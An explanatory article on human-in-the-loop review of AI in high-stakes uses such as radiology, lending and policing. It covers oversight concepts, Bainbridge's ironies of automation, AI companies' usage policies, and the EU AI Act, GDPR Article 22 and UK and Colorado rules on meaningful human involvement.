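# Human-in-the-loop review as a safeguard for AI in sensitive uses

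## What does a human in the loop do?

In human-in-the-loop review, the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect only after a person has reviewed or approved it. Hospitals, banks, employers, police forces, welfare offices and armies use AI this way because a wrong output can deprive someone of health, income, liberty or life. The practice is part of human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. Oversight also includes audits and the power to stop the system.

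For example, a patient comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. Software analyses the images for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and assigns them a probability. A radiologist then examines the same images, considers the patient's history and signs a report. The radiologist is the reviewer, the person who checks the software's output before it takes effect. If she rejects or changes that output, her decision is called an override.

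Software and radiologists make different mistakes on such scans, which is the main reason for using both. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared an AI system with routine radiology reports on 495 scans, 197 of which showed bleeding. The AI missed 8 of the bleeds and the reports missed 16, but the AI also falsely flagged 46 of the 298 scans without bleeding, compared with 11 for the reports. In a larger set of 3,902 examinations, *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* found 24 bleeds that a first radiologist had missed and at least one program had flagged. A second radiologist caught 16 of them, and both radiologists missed the other 8. Human readers could often dismiss the false alarms easily, but *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which a false alarm added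 1 minute 14 seconds to the median reading time. These retrospective comparisons of people and software show how much a hospital might gain by combining the two, but not whether radiologists would achieve that gain when they read scans with the software's marks on screen.

### In, on and over the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the main terms by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. Someone on the loop is usually called an operator, meaning a person who watches a system that is already acting and may have to take over.

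The labels apply to particular decisions, so one machine can have several. Baum and Laux's example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or object, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, if the hospital lets the head-scan software move suspicious scans up the queue without asking anyone, the radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis and at most on the loop for the order in which patients are diagnosed.

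A person over the loop sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its overall results, rather than approving single outputs or watching them arrive. Shepherdson (2026), in *Part I* of an article for compliance professionals, gives as examples a committee that examines risky uses before deployment, staff who track incidents and declining performance, and executives who decide whether to expand, pause or retire a system. Baum and Laux treat much of this as on-the-loop work done either later (a weekly audit) or in advance (limits on what the system may do). What this work can achieve depends on its timing. An audit on Friday may improve next month's scans, but it can't help the patient whose bleed everyone missed on Tuesday. Interest in this kind of control is nevertheless growing. After a series of roundtables, the Bank of England (2026) reported that several participants wanted more testing,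 monitoring and guardrails on outcomes, partly because AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps, challenge the idea of a human in the loop.

Writers use these terms differently. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC (2020), uses "human-over-the-loop" for a supervisor who can take over when the AI meets something unexpected, which most other writers would call "on the loop". Some of the vocabulary comes from debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted weapons by whether a human must order each attack, can abort it, or has no part in it, and called for a ban on fully autonomous ones. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons the same month. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, and read it as requiring a human in the loop for lethal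 force for the time being. It also noted that the Pentagon used the term "semi-autonomous weapon system" for what campaigners called a "human-in-the-loop weapon".

Machine-learning engineers often use "human in the loop" to mean a person who labels the examples from which a model learns. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* discusses how tired or disagreeing labellers put errors into the training data. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses the term for guidance, error correction and final decisions alike. Labelling affects how good a model is on average, but it is no substitute for review because it does not let anyone stop a wrong output before it reaches a patient or a job applicant.

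### What oversight is for

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harms rarer and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. The first is handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, a radiologist reads the images unaided if they never reach the AI server. The second is error detection, in which the system seems to be working and the person must notice that a particular output is wrong, such as a highlighted "bleed" that is actually a harmless calcification. The third is synergy, in which the person and system together do better than either would alone.

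Synergy is hard because a reviewer adds errors as well as removing them. Some simple arithmetic makes the point. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. Overriding a yes-or-no answer reverses it, so the share of wrong final decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

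Suppose an AI errs in a fraction *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its bad answers but wrongly overrides a fraction *f* of its good ones. Review improves on the AI alone only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a system that errs in 5% of cases, *c*/*f* must exceed 19, so a reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of the good answers must catch more than 38% of the bad ones. For a system that errs in 1% of cases, the ratio must exceed 99, and the same reviewer cannot even match the AI alone. Synergy also requires the joint error rate to be lower than the person's own. This calculation treats all errors as equal, but many hospitals would accept several false alarms to avoid one missed bleed.

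A reviewer needs calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Reviewers can trust the system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it lowers *c*. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, and it raises *f*. Rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without examining them, reduces both *c* and *f* to zero and leaves the system's own error rate unchanged.

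Combining human review with AI can improve results, but this is not guaranteed. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, which covered 682 patients with head injuries, found that the software and junior radiologists together detected bleeding better than either did alone. However, *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, lists the belief that mixed systems are superior as one of several flawed assumptions about oversight. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing expected an automatic system to adjust the stabiliser while pilots dealt with anything unusual, but the pilots had little training on the system and struggled to override it in the emergencies that led to two fatal crashes.

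### Knowledge, power and layers

To intervene, a person must be able to see the problem and act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) expand this into four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In their example of a failure of self-control, someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, even with a good dashboard, lacks control over her own attention if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

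It is easy to make a human reviewer appear to have power they lack. Sterz and colleagues mention stop buttons that do not work and workplaces that ignore the person's decision by default. EDPS describes a real case, the algorithm that the English exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

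Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways a reviewer can lack knowledge. The relevant information may not exist, she may not notice it, or she may misread it. A radiologist may overlook a confidence score on her screen during a busy shift, or see it without knowing that the tool is overconfident on scans from a different machine. People also seem to feel less knowledgeable when they have less power. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. If so, an organisation that withholds them from its reviewers cannot fairly blame those reviewers when something goes wrong.

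Because no single person can see everything, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report for an individual patient. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists and safety staff review many cases, weekly or monthly, for patterns that no single scan would reveal, such as a cluster of overrides after a software update or more errors in one group of patients. They can restrict or suspend the tool, or ask for retraining. In the compliance layer, compliance officers and regulators check the system against the law, its certification and its contracts, and can order changes or withdraw approval. People in every layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they share their findings with the other layers.

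Baum and Laux give another reason for the extra layers. A reviewer whose approval the process requires is part of that process and has a queue to clear, so she may lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They would even reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on the 2025 seminar that produced the framework, includes a talk that counts approving outputs as one way to serve oversight's goals. This broader usage is more common. Under either usage, the reviewer may still lose critical distance, and someone independent at another layer can partly compensate for that.

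The framework's developers tried it out by documenting four uses: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. That is good evidence that the framework helps people find gaps on paper, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that adopt it do less harm.

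### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met these difficulties long before modern AI, in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on the subject, argues that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with machines. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

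Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not maintain. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the process swings around the target. An expert who only monitors for long enough loses this skill and controls the process like a novice. He also doesn't know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called on in an emergency doesn't have that time. Emergencies also require more skill than usual because the process is behaving strangely. So handover may be very hard in practice, even though it seems the least demanding of the three aims.

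Watching is no easier, since studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

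Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She calls this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen, however attentive he is. He can only ask whether they look acceptable, using the judgement that the company had found inadequate.

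This objection is too strong for some kinds of review. A radiologist can compare the software's answer with the scan itself, earlier scans and the patient's symptoms, and a reviewer with independent evidence can catch errors in a system that is better than she is on average. The radiologist also keeps her skill, as long as she continues to read the images herself rather than only checking the software's marks. The objection is strongest when the reviewer sees little beyond the system's output or has no time to look at anything else.

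Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or train on a simulator if that was not possible. She also wanted computers to make decisions by methods and at a speed the operator could follow, even if this made them somewhat less efficient. For failures that would unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. These measures cost money, and the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

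## Why is human review made a condition for sensitive uses of AI?

AI companies write this condition into the rules that their customers must accept. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, customers may not automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI gives twelve areas as examples, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, migration and law enforcement. The October 2025 version referred to high-stakes "decisions", but the new one also covers transactions, submissions and other steps. A customer would therefore struggle to argue that an AI agent filing someone's asylum claim is exempt because it makes no decision. OpenAI does not say who should do the review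 or how thorough it must be.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers its Claude models and took effect on 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to implement a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the customer must tell the individual concerned that AI was involved. The rule covers eleven areas. For example, a landlord can ask Claude to rank rental applications, but someone competent to judge the applications must consider the ranking before the landlord rejects anyone. For machinery that could injure people, the reviewer is replaced by an operator, who must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any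 time. The equipment must also enforce its own limits on speed, force or dose, whatever the model's output.

The previous version, in effect from 15 September 2025, was narrower in one respect. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 text has no such limit, so a bank that uses Claude internally to recommend which loans to refuse must have a qualified person review the recommendations, even if applicants never see them.

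The new text is less strict about who may carry out the review. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents, preserves a 2025 clause calling for review by "a qualified professional in that field". Relevant training or experience is now enough unless the law requires a licence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions and found that seven broad categories had become eleven named areas, and that automatically generated content for publication, such as news, was no longer on the list. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but ending the consumer-facing limit looks like a real extension.

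Anthropic originally relied less on review. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required a professional to check legal, medical and financial advice to consumers, but prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about people's creditworthiness, employment or housing. Anthropic now allows AI to be used in those fields if a person reviews the decisions. The change may be smaller than it looks, since a decision that a person reviews is arguably no longer automated, but customers now have explicit permission. The condition is hard to enforce. Anthropic can suspend a customer it suspects of breaking the rules, but it could rarely tell from its monitoring whether a loan officer had read a recommendation before approving it.

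### Uses that review does not make acceptable

Both companies forbid some uses even with human review. Anthropic's customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whether to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute, sentence or release someone. Anthropic says such a suggestion is not a high-risk recommendation, so approval by a detective or judge does not make it acceptable. It also forbids predictive policing and weapons development. OpenAI prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and using only personal traits or profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime.

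The companies allow for exceptions. OpenAI permits some policing and national security work that it has reviewed and approved, and requires customers doing this work to preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers.

Human review can correct a mistaken output, but some objections to a use of AI do not depend on mistakes. A system that identified every face in a public square without error might be more oppressive than one that often failed. Green (2021) likewise argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the government should not use an algorithm, even with human oversight, if it violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to a decision.

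### What makes a use sensitive

The uses on these lists can do severe harm. Anthropic's list covers grading exams that determine admission or graduation, but not every classroom test, and it exempts household devices that can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. Both companies also mention rights separately from safety and money, since a person can lose a right, such as permission to stay in a country, without immediate injury or financial loss.

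Irreversibility and difficulty of appeal help to explain why a person should check before the action rather than after a complaint, though neither company names them as tests. Green points out that a right to human intervention afterwards requires people who have already been harmed to start the process. Many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and a remedy may come slowly. Suppose a system wrongly refuses a benefit to a group of people and harms them all equally. If 30% of them win an appeal, and back payment undoes 80% of the harm to each of those, appeals undo 24% of the total harm. Almost none of the harm from an unnecessary amputation is reversible, so even a perfect appeals process would achieve little.

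Where the law allows, Anthropic waives prior review for some decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour. A customer can let Claude's recommendation trigger payment of an insurance claim, approval of care that a clinician has ordered, or the award of a public benefit. A reduced payment or conditional approval still needs review. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect the individual, because an insurer that pays too much bears the loss itself. It is less safe for public benefits, because an agency may later reclaim money it granted by mistake. Loan approvals are not exempt, perhaps because a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it.

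### Catching errors and knowing the context

The usual reason for requiring human review is that a reviewer may catch the system's mistakes. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of software that searches airline passenger records for possible criminals. Because the software produces only probabilities, police officers review its results before deciding whether to investigate a traveller further. Corrêa and colleagues accept that such reviewers may rely too heavily on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but they still think it is better to have the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view.

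Catching errors is a reason for human review only where reviewers can tell which outputs to distrust. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, uses the example of a tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while doctors manage 80%. Doctors who followed their own opinion whenever they disagreed with DocBot would reduce accuracy to 80%. If the diagnosis is a yes-or-no answer, doctors improve on DocBot only if they override its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they override its right ones. Most of the research that Green and In-Mind cite suggests that people find it difficult to tell which outputs are wrong.

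Reviewers are more likely to improve a decision if they have information that the system lacks. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that he has a learning disability or is looking after his siblings. She can then extend his deadlines or assess him in another way, which a rigid standard would not allow. Green finds the same tension throughout public services, where officials must follow rules to treat everyone equally but also respond to individual circumstances. There is no objectively correct balance between the two. Governments adopt algorithms partly to make decisions more consistent, then rely on reviewers to restore some discretion.

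Green was writing in 2021, largely about tools such as risk scores, which apply predetermined rules. This argument is weaker now that a language model can read a student's letter about problems at home. But the model can't use facts that nobody has written down. The teacher learns them by asking, which a reviewer can't do if they see only the file the model used and have no time for a phone call. Discretion can also allow prejudice to affect decisions. Green cites studies in which US judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

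Anthropic's rules do not require human review when Claude applies a fixed rule or formula without judging the individual. This leaves a gap, because someone with unusual circumstances may need human review most in that situation, where only a person could make an exception.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Human review provides a person who can be held responsible for a decision. Corrêa and colleagues note that AI has no legal personality, so a court cannot hold it liable. They say liability serves to compensate victims and deter bad conduct, and human oversight makes it easier to hold somebody liable. However, the organisation using the system can also pay compensation, and the threat of damages can deter it whether or not an employee approved each output. Human review must therefore add something more, such as the extra care people take when they expect to have to justify a decision.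 A reviewer can take that care only if she has some control over the outcome.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines cases in which people had responsibility but little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over it. This protects the system at the expense of the nearest human. It can happen by accident, because of how the system is structured and how the media report a failure.

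One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the clogged filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

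Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that public blame fell on them even though designers, managers and regulators had shaped what they could see and do. She has the same concern about the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

A reviewer at a desk can be in the same position as these machine operators. Anthropic makes the reviewer responsible for the accuracy of what she approves and requires that she have authority to change it, but sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. An insurer could give a nurse hundreds of proposed denials to review a day, then blame her when one proved wrong because she had signed it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions of power, knowledge and self-control are a reasonable test of whether she can fairly be held responsible.

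### Respect and public acceptance

Having a person involved in a decision can show respect for the person being judged, which is a reason for human review even if the reviewer makes no fewer mistakes than the system. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and a philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context. Someone facing deportation may reasonably want a person to hear her case, even if software would decide such cases more accurately on average.

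But she wants a hearing, and an official who approves the software's recommendation in ten seconds has not given her one. Telling her that a human had decided her case would be misleading. The argument is stronger for some decisions than others. A patient with a suspected stroke may care much more about speed and accuracy than about who reads the scan, and Green himself accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

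The benefit of human involvement with the clearest evidence is public acceptance. In-Mind describes a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. These studies cover both people affected by AI decisions and members of the public imagining future uses. In-Mind's sources include a 2021 review by Langer and Landers of research on workers and outside observers. People expect a human to prevent bad outcomes and to consider their circumstances. Some also think a human would be easier to persuade, or could explain the decision and take responsibility for it.

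Acceptance can rise even if all of these expectations are wrong. Patients may trust DocBot's diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if she cannot explain it and the hospital gives her no authority to change it. A human whose role is purely symbolic can also make a system feel more familiar, as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

Acceptance has some value, since patients who refuse a good tool lose its benefits. But if review raises trust without reducing errors, patients may not seek the second opinion that would have protected them. The hospital also has an interest in reassuring patients, and a reviewer who does little else may be enough to serve it. Review's effect on trust may not last either, as In-Mind predicts that attitudes will change as AI systems become more capable and familiar.

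### Does the condition legitimise bad systems?

Green thinks false reassurance is a general problem with human oversight policies. He surveyed 41 documents, made up of proposed and enacted laws, official guidance, and papers and court cases on risk-assessment tools in the United States. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Rules against solely automated decisions had no effect on many controversial tools, because a person already made the final decision. They also gave organisations a reason to add a person with only a nominal role. Most evidence suggested that people could not provide the protection these policies assumed. Green concluded that the policies did harm, because they made governments feel safe in adopting flawed tools and let vendors and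 agencies pass the blame to front-line staff.

His examples show how this can work. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion about its scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and said that staff should override it where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania said that its child-welfare screening tool had few, if any, unintended adverse effects, given its workers' willingness to use their own discretion. All three treated the human's freedom to disagree with the tool as a reason to accept it, but that freedom also makes it easy to blame the human for any error that gets through. The examples are good evidence of how officials and vendors defended the tools, but weaker evidence that they would have given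 them up if they could not cite human review.

Green proposes that a government agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves human decisions. The agency could not use the tool until the justification had received public review and approval. Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone or to ban them altogether.

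Defenders of the requirement can accept much of this. Corrêa and colleagues call human involvement a normative and political choice, which a society might keep even if machines could do all the oversight. That answers Green where review is meant to provide respect or empathy, but it does not support the claim that review catches errors. In-Mind calls the EU's oversight requirement "at best, empirically naïve", but recommends making review work by defining the reviewer's role, training her and giving her suitable conditions, while treating her as only one layer of protection. Review can catch errors, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's mistakes.

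Anthropic's 2026 rules partly address Green's complaint about vague definitions by specifying who is qualified to review, what authority reviewers need and when they must act. The rules do not require customers to show that their reviewers catch any errors.

Much of the disagreement is about whether review is necessary or sufficient for using a tool. If it is only necessary, the tool must also pass tests of its accuracy and suitability, and having a reviewer cannot excuse failing them. Green's criticism applies most strongly when an agency treats review as sufficient and answers doubts about a tool's accuracy by pointing to the reviewer who signs off.

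## What do laws count as real human involvement?

Laws use human involvement in two ways. The EU's AI Act makes it a duty, so organisations may use certain systems only if competent people oversee them. In data protection law, and in a new Colorado statute, it works more like a threshold, because some protections apply only if software made the decision or had enough influence on it. An organisation can avoid those protections altogether by giving a person a real part in the decision, so the definition of "real" matters more here than when involvement is a duty.

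### Oversight as a duty: the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, the organisation that makes a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses named in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices.

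Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build the controls into the product or tell the deployer what to put in place.

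Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly where the system gives recommendations for a person to act on. This is a weak requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still follow a wrong recommendation. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual was enough. Article 14 doesn't limit the share of errors that overseers may miss or require anyone to measure that share.

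The EU AI Act does not generally require a human in the loop. A high-risk system may act by itself while an operator watches, as long as the operator can intervene and this level of oversight suits the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. But two people looking at the same blurred frame tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

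EU or national law can waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to arrest or deportation in these fields. Where a country uses the waiver, one officer may be enough, but the other requirements of Article 14 still apply.

Article 26, as published by the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. Police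 who run face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours. They may not rely solely on a match to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff and resources, so it sets no minimum time per case. A bank could give one trained loan officer 500 files a day. To object, a regulator would have to argue that she lacked the necessary support, or that nobody could oversee the system effectively at that speed. The Act has no clear equivalent to Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control, which means that a reviewer can keep her attention on the task.

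None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

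An organisation cannot avoid the duties by adding a reviewer, because a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that purpose depends on how the provider presents the system in its instructions, contracts and marketing. Software sold to rank job applicants is therefore high-risk whether the recruiter reads every CV or none. The Commission published the guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, and they would not be binding even in final form. Article 6 of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate how well someone would do a job.

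### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a human took a real part in the original decision, Article 22 does not apply, including these safeguards, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

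Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a token human review. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, tried to prevent this in guidelines on automated decisions that it finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the review to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

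In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to a stage before the final decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's final step would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not bind the agency and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

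After SCHUFA, a loan officer's presence matters less than the weight she gives the score. Outsiders can't easily observe that weight, so a dispute may depend on who has to prove it. Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said that two members of a specialist team had to agree on each deactivation. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and found that the decisions were not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. A company in Uber's position therefore needs evidence of what its staff did in the particular case, as well as a written procedure.

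### The United Kingdom's version

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The statute includes the word "meaningful", which the EU authorities had put only in guidance, but does not define it further. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

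Older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests that real human involvement requires reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. An organisation can now make most significant decisions without any human involvement if, as Article 22C requires, it informs people about those decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An ordinary British lender therefore has less reason than a German one to pretend that a person took part, because it can lawfully decide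 without one. However, more people may receive a fully automated decision and have to ask for a human afterwards. As Green argued about rights of this kind, many people harmed by a decision won't know how to do that.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado uses a different threshold. Its Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 AI law, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and public services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Act may therefore apply even when a human makes the final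 decision.

The Colorado Department of Law then had to define when a factor is trivial. In August 2026, its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for comment. Suppose an employer bases a hiring decision 90% on interviews and work samples and 10% on an AI score. Under Standard 1, a factor was trivial only if its impact was trifling or incidental, and the greater importance of other factors was not enough to make it so. The AI score would probably not have been trivial. Under Standard 2, a factor could be trivial if independent factors played a significantly larger role, so the employer would have had a good argument that the Act did not apply. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, also judged that companies could more easily place a tool outside the Act under Standard 2.

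Both drafts included a presumption of influence that the employer could rebut, and the attorney general kept one in the rules he adopted on 19 November 2026. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). Under that text, the state presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, had reasonable time and the authority to do so, and understood the subject. This test is closer to Standard 2 than to Standard 1, but adds a time requirement.

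In the rules' hiring example, a manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

Tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review fall outside the Act's definition. This means employers don't have to treat every search function as a decision tool, but a summary can still influence a decision. If a language model leaves an applicant's best project out of its summary, the recruiter may reject her without seeing a score.

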